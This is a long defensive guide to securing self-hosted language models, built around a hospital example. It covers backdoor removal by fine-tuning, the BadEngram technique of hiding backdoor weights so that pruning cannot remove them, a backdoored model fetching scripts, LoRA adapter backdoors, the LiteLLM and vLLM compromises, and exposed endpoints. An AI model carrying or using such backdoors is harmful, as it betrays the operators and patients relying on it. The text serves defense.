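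A newer approach tries to remove unknown backdoors by training away a known one. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics* (2026), a summary for programmers of a study by Huang and colleagues, covers 115 experiments on removing backdoors from agents. Training away one known backdoor also removed 87% of the unknown ones. This is the most encouraging result for an operator who doesn't know the trigger, but the models still detected triggers after they had stopped acting on them. Later fine-tuning might reconnect that detection to a harmful response, so an operator should repeat the tests after every round of training.

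The case for compression as a defense is weaker. ProjectDiscovery trained its backdoor on a version of Qwen compressed to four bits per weight, then ran it successfully in a 16-bit version. Six of the 12 Phi-4-mini models in Microsoft's test also learned their backdoors on compressed weights, and the detector recovered a working trigger from every one. Neither team tested what the agencies suggest, which is compressing a model that already has a backdoor. But their results show that a backdoor does not need very precise weights, so there is little reason to expect that rounding them will reliably destroy it.

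The case for pruning is stronger, because if a backdoor uses weights that ordinary requests hardly need, removing the least-used weights might remove the backdoor. BadEngram shows how an attacker could prevent this. Its harmful values sit in connecting weights that the model also uses to retrieve ordinary knowledge, so pruning them could impair the model's normal performance. An operator who knew which weights had changed could restore the original values from a clean copy of the model, but an operator with a clean copy could run that instead.

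Fine-tuning is therefore worth doing when an organisation already needs to adapt a model to its work, and any effect on a backdoor is a bonus. As a security measure alone, it adds cost, can weaken the model's built-in protections, and leaves the operator unsure whether there was a backdoor to remove. If a detector recovers a working trigger, retraining is seldom the best response. The trigger shows that someone tampered with the model or its training data, and they may have planted another, so the operator should discard the model and find out where it came from.

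## Serving software, exposed endpoints and isolation

A model that passes every check on its origin, files, template and behaviour can still run on software that an attacker controls. When a nurse asks the hospital's summariser about a letter, the request goes through several programs before it reaches the weights.

| Layer | Its job | What an attacker who controls it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway, such as LiteLLM | Checks users' keys and passes requests to one or more models | Read prompts and answers, and steal keys for other services |
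| Inference server, such as vLLM or Ollama | Loads the weights, applies the chat template and produces the answer | Change prompts or answers, and copy the weights |
| Libraries, such as PyTorch | Do the calculations and decode images or video | Run commands with the server's permissions |
| Container | Packages the server with its libraries and separates it from the rest of the machine | Put malware into every copy of the server |
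| Accelerator driver | Lets the operating system use the graphics processor | Possibly take over the whole machine |

An attacker who compromises one of these layers does not need to change the model. A compromised server could delete the line about allergies from every summary while the weights still matched the publisher's signed hashes.

### A serious flaw in vLLM

GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), a security notice dated 2 February, describes a flaw in vLLM that let an outsider run commands on the server by sending it a link to a specially made video. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) lists the flaw's severity as 9.8 out of 10.

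The attack combined two faults. First, when vLLM received an invalid image, it returned an error message that revealed an object's location in memory. Operating systems put a program's data at random locations to make attacks harder. According to *CVE-2026-22778* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the leaked location cut the number of guesses an attacker needed from four billion to about eight. Second, vLLM passes videos to an image library called OpenCV, which contains its own copy of the video software FFmpeg. That copy could write past the end of the memory reserved for a picture, which gave the attacker a way to take control.

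Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw critical because the attacker needed neither an account nor any action by a user. A default installation of vLLM has no authentication. Setting an API key, a password that programs send with each request, didn't prevent the attack because one of the server's routes processed the video before checking the key.

The flaw affects vLLM versions 0.8.3 to 0.14.0, and version 0.14.1 fixes it. Only servers running a model that accepts video are at risk, so a hospital with a text-only summariser is safe from this attack. Updating vLLM does not necessarily fix flaws in the libraries it depends on. PyTorch's January 2026 memory flaw needs a separate update, as do the diffusers flaws on servers that generate images.

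Many operators don't install the fixes. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical* (Hinton, 2026) reports a July 2026 scan by Censys, which sells internet-scanning tools. Censys found 113,926 public servers running n8n, which connects AI models to services such as Slack, Google Drive and databases. It could read the software version on 89% of them, and 76% of those, or about 77,000 servers, ran a release with at least one critical flaw. Some of these may have had other protection, so an attacker could not necessarily break into all of them. But n8n stores the credentials for everything it connects to, so one break-in could give access to many other systems.

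### The LiteLLM compromise

Attackers could exploit a developer mistake in the vLLM case, but on 24 March 2026 they put malicious code directly into LiteLLM, a popular package that gives programs a single way to reach many models, both self-hosted and commercial. Two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, appeared that day on PyPI, the main public store of Python packages.

The attack began with Trivy, a free vulnerability scanner. Akamai reports that a group called TeamPCP stole an access token for Trivy and used it on 19 March to tamper with 76 of the 77 version labels of the component that runs Trivy in automatic build systems. LiteLLM's build system used Trivy. In LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the developers say they believe the compromise came from there, and that the attackers bypassed the normal release process and uploaded the packages directly to PyPI. The source code on GitHub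 was clean throughout, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack.

Versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 of litellm contained malware that searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, then sent them to an outside address. Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that the malware in 1.82.7 ran only after a program imported the package, while installing 1.82.8 was enough.

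PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions. It says they were removed 2 hours 32 minutes after upload, whereas LiteLLM says about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure fits the download count better. LiteLLM is normally downloaded 15 to 20 million times a week, or roughly 1,700 times a minute, so 40 minutes would produce only about 70,000 downloads even if everyone received the newest version. Using the longer period, PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installations were set to fetch the newest version instead of a fixed one. The number of victims is unknown because automatic build systems often download the same package many times.

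LiteLLM's official container was unaffected because it specified the exact version of each package. However, some agent frameworks install LiteLLM automatically, so an organisation could have received it without choosing it.

### Lists, fixed versions and signed packages

An organisation needs a list of its software to find out whether it has a bad package. NCSC New Zealand and its partner agencies advise keeping a software bill of materials (SBOM) as well as an AIBOM. An SBOM lists every package in an application with its version, including those that other packages brought in. If the hospital had kept an SBOM for each application, it could have searched for LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 in minutes. Zentera's *How to Secure a Self-Hosted LLM Inference Server* recommends that the list also cover the container's base software and the drivers, which a list of Python packages leaves out.

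An SBOM is best generated from a lock file, which records the exact version of every package an application installs. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, tested SBOM tools on 2,414 open-source projects in four programming languages and found that the tools produced accurate and consistent lists from lock files. Earlier studies had found the tools unreliable, but those studies mostly used project files, which name only the packages a developer chose directly and often allow a range of versions.

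A lock file with hashes also prevents unexpected upgrades. A server that installed from one made before 24 March would have kept getting the older, clean LiteLLM. PyPI warns that the common command `pip freeze` does not give this protection, because it records versions without hashes. A lock file created during the attack would have recorded the malicious version.

PyPI therefore also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore package versions less than, say, three days old. Since PyPI removed both LiteLLM versions within hours, a three-day cooldown would have blocked them. But a cooldown also delays security fixes, which matters with a flaw like the one in vLLM. The update tools Dependabot and Renovate exempt security updates for this reason. That exemption is reasonable, but staff should confirm that an urgent update comes from the project before they install it.

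Other measures make a malicious upload harder to carry out or easier to notice. After the attack, LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers, a PyPI system that replaces permanent upload tokens with ones that expire quickly. It also produces signed build records. LiteLLM now also signs its containers, and advises users to take the public key from one fixed version of its code so that an attacker cannot quietly replace it. In July 2026, PyPI stopped accepting new files for releases more than 14 days old, which prevents an attacker with a stolen token from adding a malicious file to a release users already trust (Willison, 2026). These measures would not expose malicious code that passed through the project's own release process, as happened in the first stage of the Ultralytics attack.

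### What a vulnerability scan catches and misses

A dependency scanner compares the packages in an SBOM with databases of known flaws. Suppose that in March 2026 the hospital had scanned a server that ran vLLM 0.14.0, OpenCV and, for one morning, LiteLLM 1.82.8.

| On the server | Likely result of the scan | Value of the result |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM 0.14.0 | Warning about CVE-2026-22778 | Urgent if the model accepts video, otherwise a false alarm |
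| The copy of FFmpeg inside OpenCV | Nothing | A miss, because another program that reads videos with this copy could also be at risk |
| LiteLLM 1.82.8, within an hour of its upload | Nothing | A miss, because nobody had reported the malware yet |

How soon a scanner warns about the vLLM flaw depends on the database it uses. GitLab's notice appeared on 2 February, but OSV's entry from the Python advisory database is dated 29 June, almost five months later. A scanner that relied on that entry alone would not have reported the flaw until then, so a scanner that draws on several databases is safer.

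False alarms like the one for a text-only model are very common. In a case study, Zhou and colleagues checked scanner warnings by hand and found that 92.0% were false, mostly because the application never ran the vulnerable code. An analysis of which functions the application could call removed 61.9% of the false alarms. At those rates, if the analysis removed no genuine warnings, it would cut 100 warnings to about 43, of which about 35 would still be false.

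Python packages often include prebuilt libraries written in other languages, and, like the missed copy of FFmpeg, these do not appear in the usual list of packages. Python's proposal for putting SBOMs inside packages gives the example of Pillow, an image library that contains 16 such libraries, none of which the scanners Syft and Grype detect. Alpha-Omega (2025), a project that funds open-source security work, found the same gap in Syft and OSV-Scanner when it tested them on Pillow.

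Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) found in *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* that only 1,878 of the 100,000 most popular Python packages include such libraries directly, but 28% either include them or depend on packages that do. The team searched for only ten known flaws and found 39 packages whose latest version contained a vulnerable library, plus another 312 that could reach the vulnerable code through their dependencies. Together, the affected packages had more than 47 million downloads a month.

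Even after a scanner finds an included library, the library's version number can mislead, because Linux distributions often repair an old version without changing its main number. For example, Debian 9's copy of the encryption library OpenSSL is still version 1.1.0l but contains fixes for 25 later flaws, so a scanner that reads only "1.1.0l" would raise 25 false alarms. Alexopoulos and colleagues built a tool that hashes the part of the library that packaging leaves unchanged and looks up the hash in a database of past Linux packages. If it finds no match, it usually calls one of the library's functions to get the version. In their test, the tool found 99.5% of the flaws and all of its warnings were correct. Among four existing methods, the highest share of correct warnings was 32.9%.

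An organisation can also get this information from the packages, if their developers supply it. Larson reports in *PEP 770 was accepted in April, what's happened since?* that more than 300 projects on PyPI include an SBOM in their packages. The tool auditwheel, which copies libraries into packages, now adds one automatically. But Alexopoulos and colleagues found that only about half of the packages with outside libraries use auditwheel, so the developers of the rest have to add an SBOM themselves.

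### How many servers outsiders can reach

Attackers need no software flaw to exploit an exposed deployment, the sixth threat class. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reported on 11 September that researchers at Mysterium VPN had found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, network addresses where AI software answers requests. Only 2% of them, about 735, had an HTTP authentication gate, which requires credentials before the web server handles a request. Mysterium has an interest in this result because it sells private network connections, a common way to protect such endpoints.

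Other teams have counted different things by different methods.

| Who counted | What they looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mysterium VPN, September 2026 | AI endpoints on the public internet | 36,769, of which 2% had an HTTP authentication gate |
| Censys, July 2026 | Any AI-related software, at every public address of the older and more common kind (IPv4) | 267,915 servers, up from 164,088 in October 2025 |
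| SentinelOne and Censys | Ollama servers | About 175,000 |
| Intruder, May 2026 | Servers with names that suggest AI, found through public records of website certificates | More than 5,000 Ollama servers, of which 31% answered a test prompt without authentication |
| Wiz, September 2026 | LiteLLM gateways | 3,074, of which 294 accepted the example administrator key |

The other 98% of endpoints in the Mysterium figure may not all have been open to everyone. An application can have its own login page without an HTTP gate, and some servers answer a status request from anyone but require a key to run the model. Intruder, which sells security scanning, used a stronger test by sending a prompt and waiting for an answer. Most of the Ollama servers it tested did not answer. The two samples are different, so the percentages can't be compared directly, but the results show why a missing gate is weak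 evidence of an open model.

An endpoint that requires a key may still be poorly protected. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026) describes gateways whose operators had never changed the example key from the instructions. That key exposed the gateways' credentials for commercial AI providers and, in Wiz's tests, could also be used to get into cloud accounts.

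The counts also don't measure how many organisations are careless. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* traced 32% of the exposed Ollama servers to large cloud companies and another 32% to telecom and home networks, where many may belong to hobbyists. Some servers may be decoys set up by researchers to attract attackers. Scans also miss servers behind firewalls, so these figures can't establish what share of all self-hosted models is exposed.

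Default settings explain some of the exposure. *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (The Hacker News, 2026), Intruder's account of its survey, reports that many AI projects come with authentication switched off. Ollama's default is safer because it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. According to TechRadar's *Over 175,000 publicly exposed Ollama AI servers discovered worldwide*, the exposed servers were reachable because their operators had changed that setting.

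### What outsiders take or change

Attackers look for exposed model servers. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions on its decoy servers between December 2025 and January 2026. Attempts began within hours of a server appearing in public scan results. One group resold access to models at 40–60% below the normal price. These attacks show that an exposed address is unlikely to stay unnoticed for long, but because the targets were decoys, they don't show how many real servers suffered losses.

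Exposed endpoints often lead to worse damage than stolen computing time. Intruder found chat histories that anyone could read, and more than 90 open agent platforms in sectors including government and finance. One platform hid the values of its stored passwords, but a visitor could still use the tools connected to them. Insecure Stack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* explains that anyone who can reach an open Ollama server can also delete its models, download others onto it or create a new one with standing instructions of their choice. A hash check at download would not reveal these later changes.

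Model weights can also be worth stealing. Alibaba gives away the original Qwen models, but a version fine-tuned on patients' letters may have memorised parts of those letters. NCSC New Zealand warns that an attacker can query such a model to recover training data or work out whether a particular person's record was included. The agencies suggest removing or disguising identifying details before training so that the model cannot memorise them.

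An attacker can steal a model faster by copying its files than by querying it. Copying a 15-gigabyte model over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes two minutes. Limiting the machine's outbound traffic to one megabyte a second would stretch that to more than four hours, long enough for someone to notice. But a fine-tune is sometimes stored as a small add-on to the original weights. An attacker could copy a 100-megabyte add-on in under two minutes even at the limited speed, so the operator also has to restrict where the machine can send data.

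### Authentication, encryption and rate limits

The first step is to make the server unreachable to anyone who doesn't need it. Insecure Stack recommends restricting Ollama to local connections, or putting it behind a private network or a web server that checks credentials. A web server in front of vLLM should check every request, because vLLM's own key failed to protect one of its routes.

Each person or program should have its own key. If all the hospital's departments share one key, the hospital cannot tell who made a suspicious request, and replacing a stolen key interrupts everybody. Staff should also change any example key before starting the server. Zentera recommends a separate, authenticated route for administration, so that someone allowed to ask questions cannot also install or delete models.

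Encrypting the connection stops others on the network from reading letters and keys as they travel, but it cannot protect either from a compromised server, because the server has to decrypt each letter to give it to the model.

Rate limits restrict how much one account can use. A hospital nurse might need 30 summaries an hour, so a limit of 100 requests an hour would rarely affect her, but it would prevent a thief with her key from reselling the hospital's capacity on any useful scale. The limit would also slow an attempt to extract training data, although an attacker could still send 2,400 requests a day with one stolen key and more with several.

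### Isolation for attacks that pass the earlier checks

All these controls depend on someone making the right choice about a model, a package or a user. Isolation limits the damage when that choice is wrong.

| Measure | How it limits damage | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound traffic denied by default | Malware cannot contact its owner or send out files | It may misuse a destination that the operator allows |
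| Few privileges | The server's account can read the model and little else | A flaw in the operating system or driver may give the attacker more |
| Read-only weights | A compromised server cannot replace the stored model | It can still change the copy in its memory, until the next restart |
| No stored credentials | Malware finds no keys to other systems | Any key that the server needs while running remains at risk |
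| Monitoring | Staff learn of an attack while they can still act | Harm that resembles normal use raises no alarm |

A server that only summarises letters can do without internet access, because it can load its model and software from internal stores. Any keys it needs should come from a secrets manager, a separate system that hands out credentials on request. An agent is harder to isolate because its work may require access to websites or package stores, and an attacker could use any permitted destination. ProjectDiscovery's backdoored model, for instance, fetched its script from GitHub, which many programming teams would allow.

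Zentera recommends recording the hash of the model in use, the identity behind each request, any blocked connections and the use of computing resources. These records are most useful when staff know what is normal. If a hospital uses its summariser for 12 hours during the day, a busy graphics processor at 3 a.m. is worth investigating immediately.

Zentera sells isolation products, and its advice includes no measurements of how often isolation has stopped a real attack. The case for isolation rests mainly on how attacks work. In the LiteLLM malware attack, for example, the theft needed an outbound connection.

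### One blocked connection

Suppose the hospital's serving machine had installed LiteLLM 1.82.8 from an internal package store that copied new releases automatically.

1. *The malware starts.* It searches the machine for passwords and keys. The hospital keeps these elsewhere, so it finds only the key that the gateway uses to reach the model.
2. *It tries to send the key out.* The destination has "litellm" in its name but does not belong to LiteLLM's developers.
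3. *The firewall blocks the connection.* Its list of permitted destinations contains only the internal stores, the secrets manager and the logging system. A looser rule that allowed any address with "litellm" in the name would have let the key out.
4. *The firewall raises an alert.* It records the time, the machine and the destination. Staff treat the alert as serious because this machine has no reason to contact the internet.
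5. *Staff respond.* They disconnect the machine, keep a copy of its disk for investigators and find version 1.82.8 in its SBOM. They then rebuild the machine with a clean version and replace the key.

Replacing the key is sensible even though the firewall blocked this attempt, because another may have succeeded by a different route. LiteLLM's developers advised anyone who had installed either version to treat every credential on the machine as stolen.

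The alert in step 4 is much easier to interpret than most scanner warnings, but only if the machine normally starts few outbound connections. Some programs check for updates or report usage statistics, and staff should switch these functions off before the server goes into service. Otherwise they may learn to ignore the alerts.

The hospital also has to search its other machines. Programmers often build containers on a machine with open internet access, and installing version 1.82.8 there would alone have started the theft. Isolating only the final server would have protected the one key on it, but every key on the build machine would still have been stolen.

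### A harm that isolation cannot stop

Isolation controls where data goes, but a model's answers still have to reach its users. Suppose the hospital also runs a programming model, and an employee asks it for code that looks up a patient by surname. The model writes code that inserts whatever the user types directly into a database query. The code works in every ordinary test, but once it is in use, someone could type part of a database command instead of a surname and retrieve every patient's record.

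The firewall would not block the answer, because it travelled from the model to the employee by the permitted route. The model needed no internet access, password or unusual permission. The harm comes later, when the hospital runs the code on a different machine.

Such code could come from a backdoor, like those demonstrated on open-weight models, or from an ordinary mistake, and the hospital can treat both the same way. A programmer should review the model's code as if a stranger had written it, and an automatic checker should look for common faults such as unsafe database queries. Summaries need a similar check against the original letter when a missing detail, such as an allergy, could hurt someone, because a firewall cannot detect omissions.

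## Matching each threat to its controls in a deployment pipeline

Most controls work against some threats but not others. For example, a firewall that stops stolen keys from leaving does not stop an unsafe database query. The table shows how seven groups of controls apply to the six threat classes. Most entries are inferred from how the attacks work, and measurements support only a few. "Some" means the control works against only part of the class.

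| Control | 1. Load-time code | 2. Hidden content | 3. Substituted model | 4. Backdoored weights | 5. Compromised serving software | 6. Exposed deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe formats | Prevents | Prevents some | Limits damage | No effect | Prevents some | No effect |
| File scanning | Detects | Detects some | Detects some | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Provenance checks | Prevents some | Prevents some | Prevents | Prevents some | Prevents some | Detects some |
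| Behavioural testing | No effect | Detects some | Detects some | Detects some | No effect | No effect |
| Dependency scanning | Detects some | Detects some | No effect | No effect | Detects | No effect |
| Access control | No effect | Limits damage | Prevents some | Limits damage | Prevents some | Prevents |
| Isolation | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage |

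*Safe formats* here means loading only weights-only files, with repository code switched off. This prevents malware from being appended to a file but does not change the chat template. It limits the damage from a substituted model, because the wrong weights cannot also run a program while loading. It also removes the few attacks on serving software that need a pickle file, such as those exploiting PyTorch's memory flaw of January 2026.

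Safe file formats do not prevent backdoors. Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026) reproduced one in an adapter, a small add-on that changes how a model behaves. The adapter was a safetensors file of about 35 megabytes and took about six minutes to train on one graphics card. An adapter therefore needs the same checks as a full model, even if the organisation has already approved the model it attaches to.

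*File scanning* includes running a model scanner, comparing templates and checking a GGUF file's length. It can find malicious content in a substituted model, but a harmless older version under the wrong name would pass. Promptfoo's *LLM Supply Chain Security* lists "weight anomalies indicating potential backdoors" among what its scanner looks for. According to the same guide, scanning cannot find subtle backdoors that respond to specific inputs, so the table does not count scanning as a control against them.

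*Provenance checks* verify the version identifiers, hashes and signatures of models and software packages. They help against many classes of threat because they reject files changed after the publisher signed them, but they fail when the publisher is the attacker. On an exposed server, checking the hash each time the model loads can reveal that an outsider has replaced the weights.

*Behavioural testing* can't prevent malicious code from running when a model loads, because loading happens before the first test question. It finds an instruction that affects every conversation far more easily than one that takes effect only after a trigger. It might expose a server that alters answers, but an attacker who only wants credentials would leave the answers unchanged.

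*Dependency scanning* helps with the first two classes because some of those attacks exploit library flaws. The diffusers flaws let repository code run without permission, and an old version of llama-cpp-python let code in a template do the same.

*Access control* restricts who can send prompts, manage the server and write to the model store. It cannot stop code that runs when a model package is loaded, because the operator's own staff open the package. It limits the damage from hidden triggers by preventing outsiders from sending them, though an ordinary user or a retrieved document might still supply one. It keeps harmful requests away from a vulnerable server only if the check happens before the request reaches the flaw, and it has no effect on a malicious update.

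*Isolation* limits the damage in every class, but it never stops an attack from starting.

### Where the published catalogues pair risks with controls

CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) comes close to a table matching threats to controls, with a description, a mitigation and an impact for each threat. It recommends using safe formats and checking a signature before loading to counter serialisation attacks. It recommends restricting access to storage and signing the model to counter tampering with weights, and a policy that keeps models with missing provenance out of service.

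In the part most relevant here, which covers on-premises infrastructure, the paper no longer pairs threats with controls and only lists signatures, network segmentation, encryption and threat detection. It also doesn't mark whether a mitigation prevents an attack, detects it or limits the damage, and none of its threat tables has a row for chat templates. The paper recommends ONNX and SavedModel as alternatives without pickle's risks, but this needs correcting because Kellas and colleagues found that both have operations attackers could abuse in some circumstances.

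The second CoSAI catalogue is the Risk Map, which came from Google, according to CoSAI's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025). It pairs threats with controls more thoroughly than the other catalogues do. It lists the risks each control addresses and the components it protects, and CoSAI defines seven roles to show who owns a control. Google's own version, for example, answers model theft with an inventory of models and data, access control, and secure-by-default tools.

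The Risk Map is weaker on supply chains. CoSAI omitted separate entries for supply-chain threats to files from the main diagram because these threats can affect nearly every stage, and it lists a fuller display as future work. The links to other organisations' frameworks are also incomplete, so a missing link does not mean that the other framework has no match. CoSAI (2025) describes the links as a best effort, and that round of work covered 15 risks and eight controls.

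NIST's catalogue is still unfinished. SP 800-53 is its list of security controls for US government systems, and an overlay selects and adapts controls from that list for a particular use. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* is the project page for five planned AI uses. The project was called COSAiS until 20 October 2026, when NIST replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order.

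In January, NIST (2026) issued an outline with a template in which each control ends with the code of a relevant attack from NIST's own taxonomy. That would pair controls with attacks, but the outline's summary table matches 11 sample controls to stages of a model's life instead. Another 48 controls are only listed, including provenance and component authenticity, the two that matter most to someone downloading a model.

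The outline also covers only predictive AI, such as forecasting when machines will fail, and the volume on generative AI comes later in the series. NIST planned to publish the first drafts by the end of June 2026, but the project page lists none. The overlays assume that an organisation already has NIST's moderate set of security controls in place, but many small teams do not.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is a European standard that follows an earlier ETSI specification. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* describes the earlier text as 13 principles, expanded into 72 trackable ones, across five phases from design to end of life. A team can see from the phases when to act, but not which threat each requirement answers. The list is most useful for finding forgotten duties after a team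 has matched threats to controls. The same is true of the eleven model mitigations from NCSC New Zealand and its partners.

### The order of the checks

A team also has to decide when to apply each control. In the sequence below, quick checks come first, and nobody loads the model until staff have checked its identity, format and contents.

1. *Request.* Someone names the model, its task, the data it will see and the systems it will be able to use. The answers determine how strict the later steps need to be.
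2. *Quarantine.* Staff download one exact version of the whole package to an isolated machine. Zentera recommends reviewing the complete repository, because loader code, tokenizers and settings can cause harm even when the weights are safe.
3. *Identity check.* Staff check the signature or hashes before converting anything.
4. *Format check.* A program rejects forbidden file types and files with unexplained extra data. CoSAI suggests putting a rule such as a ban on pickle into the same deployment policy that sets whose signatures to accept.
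5. *Scan.* A file that the scanner cannot fully read counts as a failure.
6. *Behavioural test.* Staff load the model for the first time, still in isolation, and run it on realistic tasks.
7. *Approval.* A named person reviews the evidence. An approved package goes into the internal registry with its hash, the organisation's signature and a statement of what the model may be used for.
8. *Check at load.* The server verifies the package again just before reading it into memory. CoSAI recommends this as well as the check after download, because someone could change the files in between.
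9. *Monitor.* Staff watch the model's commands, network connections and use of computing resources.
10. *Rescan.* Staff repeat the scans when the rules change or a new kind of attack becomes public.
11. *Withdraw.* Staff remove the model from the registry and stop every server that runs it.

Zentera advises organisations to prepare for the last step by deciding who will take the server offline, which evidence to save first and what will happen to programs that depend on the model. It also recommends keeping backups so that staff can return to an earlier version.

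### A volunteer's compressed model for a coding agent

Suppose the hospital's programmers want a coding agent and have only a modest graphics card. They choose a volunteer's GGUF copy of a well-known seven-billion-parameter coding model, compressed to about four bits per weight. The details in the table are invented.

| Step | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The agent will read the hospital's source code and run commands | Treat as high risk |
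| Quarantine | One 4.7-gigabyte file, with its version and hash on record | Continue |
| Identity check | No signature. A second hub has the same file, but nothing ties it to the original publisher | Record the weights as unverified |
| Format check | A valid GGUF file with only padding after the last tensor | Pass |
| Scan | Three template lines differ from the publisher's original, all concerning how the agent calls tools | Use the publisher's template |
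| Behavioural test | No suspicious command in 300 coding tasks, and a trigger search finds nothing | Pass |
| Approval | The weights are still unverified, and the agent can run commands | Refuse this copy and compress the original in-house |
| Check at load | The in-house copy matches the signed hash in the registry | Start the server |
| Monitor | In week three, the firewall blocks a request for an unfamiliar package | Investigate |
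| Rescan | In month four, a new template rule finds no match | Keep the model |
| Withdraw | In month six, researchers report a backdoor in the publisher's original | Withdraw every copy |

The hospital refuses the volunteer's file even though no check found anything wrong with it. The volunteer used private sample texts to decide which weights to round most carefully, so staff cannot repeat the compression and compare the results. The behavioural test cannot rule out tampering either. If the agent misbehaved on 1% of ordinary tasks, a test of 300 tasks would reveal this about 95% of the time, but the test provides almost no evidence about a trigger that never appeared in it.

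If the hospital compresses the original model in-house, it no longer has to trust the volunteer, and the work takes little more than some staff time. Staff then put the in-house copy through the identity check, format check, scan and behavioural test before approval, and sign it, as CoSAI advises. The approver could reasonably have accepted the volunteer's copy if the model had no tools and only summarised public documents.

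The behavioural test is more informative when its results are compared with a baseline. Promptfoo recommends running the same tests on a fine-tuned model and its base, and this works equally well for a compressed model and its original. In one of Promptfoo's sample configurations, a check fails if the share of bad responses rises by more than 5% from an earlier baseline. If staff read this as five percentage points, a small test would often fail by chance, because two extra bad responses in 25 tests raise the share by eight points.

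The blocked package in week three doesn't necessarily mean that the model is malicious. In an interview with Help Net Security, Jaushin Lee describes a campaign called Phantom Raven, in which attackers look for package names that AI coding tools invent, register those names in public stores, and fill the packages with malware. A model that isn't malicious can therefore lead an agent to install an attacker's program, and checking the model's files would not reveal the danger. The hospital's agent was safe because it could install packages only from an internal store.

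Compressing the model in-house protected the hospital from the volunteer, but the withdrawal shows that the compressed copy could still contain the publisher's backdoor. Staff can use the AIBOMs to find every application built on that model, including any fine-tuned versions. Restoring last month's copy would not help if it came from the same original, so the backup has to be a different model or an unaffected release.

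### Why three checks may be little better than one

The volunteer's file passed the format check, the scan and the behavioural test. Together, these results are stronger evidence that the file is safe if the checks miss different attacks than if they miss the same ones.

Suppose each of three checks misses 30% of attacks. If the misses are independent, the share of attacks that pass all three is:

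0.30 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.027, or 2.7%

If all three miss exactly the same attacks, the share is 30%, and the second and third checks have added nothing. Most real combinations probably fall in between. Let *s* be the share of attacks that none of the checks can see, and *m* the rate at which each check independently misses the rest. Then:

- miss rate of one check = s + (1 − s) × m
- miss rate of all three = s + (1 − s) × m³

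The table keeps each check's own miss rate at 30% and changes only the shared blind spot.

| Attacks that no check can see | Attacks that pass all three | Out of 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.7% | 27 |
| 10% | 11.0% | 110 |
| 20% | 20.2% | 202 |
| 30% | 30% | 300 |

Even a 10% blind spot makes the combined miss rate four times what it would be if the checks were independent. A team can't tell which row applies from each check's miss rate alone. It needs results from all three checks on the same attacks.

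Scanners often share blind spots. In the test by Qin and colleagues, ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling all failed to analyse the same seven specially packaged files. Different kinds of controls can also miss the same threat, since a backdoor with a rare trigger can pass a scanner, a sandbox and a behavioural test.

The 30% ceiling also depends on attackers not adapting. An attacker who knows which checks a company uses can choose an attack that all of them miss, and then nearly every attempt may succeed.

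More checks also mean more false alarms. If each of three checks wrongly flags 5% of harmless models and the errors are independent, about 14% of harmless models will set off at least one alarm. A team with little time should therefore prefer a few controls that fail for different reasons, so that an attack that defeats one does not automatically defeat the others. For example, an identity check depends on the publisher's key and honesty, a format rule depends on the loading software, and a firewall depends on its list of destinations.

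### What to pay for first

Security vendors disagree about whether to start with checks on the model or with segmentation, which divides a network so that each machine can reach only what it needs. Lee, whose company Zentera sells segmentation, told Help Net Security that a company with money for only one project should segment its developers' environment before buying tools to monitor AI, because segmentation can contain even attacks that nobody foresaw.

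Lee accepts that pressure from auditors, or a development process built around AI, may lead a company to buy monitoring first. He also says that very sensitive data would change his answer, but then recommends segmentation for that case too. He therefore gives no case in which he thinks another control would reduce risk more than segmentation.

Promptfoo, which makes scanning and testing tools, focuses on the model. It considers file scanning necessary but insufficient, and says behavioural risks are often more dangerous than malicious code because they are harder to detect. Its guide recommends blocking deployment when a scan or behavioural test fails. The guide's summary covers file scanning and behavioural testing but not isolation.

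Neither vendor gives figures for the losses its approach has prevented. Lee focuses mostly on malware that spreads from a programmer's machine, while Promptfoo focuses mostly on models that give bad answers. The guidance on Zentera's website is less one-sided than the interview because it recommends provenance checks, scanning and isolation together, each for a different purpose.

Public incidents give Lee's view some support independent of his interests. The two malicious LiteLLM versions were downloaded more than 119,000 times in a few hours, while the five malicious GGUF models that Düzgün reported had 2,428 downloads. Downloads are a poor measure of harm, but the difference suggests that attacks through ordinary software packages deserve attention before exotic attacks on weights.

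A break-even calculation can help an organisation apply this to its own budget:

yearly chance of an attack at which a control pays for itself = yearly cost ÷ (loss from the attack × share of the loss prevented)

Suppose a serious break-in would cost the hospital $1 million. If segmentation costs $40,000 a year and prevents 60% of the loss, it pays for itself when the yearly chance of a break-in is above about 6.7%. If fixed versions, hashes and a format rule prevent only 30% of the loss but take $5,000 of staff time, they pay for themselves at a lower chance, above about 1.7%. These figures are invented, and the hospital would have to estimate its own.

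Much of the disagreement about which controls should come first therefore disappears once the nearly free ones are in place. Refusing pickle files, pinning versions and closing the server to the internet are mostly matters of changing settings. A company can then spend its first substantial money on network segmentation, which also helps against threats unrelated to AI. Extensive behavioural testing should come earlier if the model will write important code or influence decisions about people, because a firewall can't detect a bad answer.

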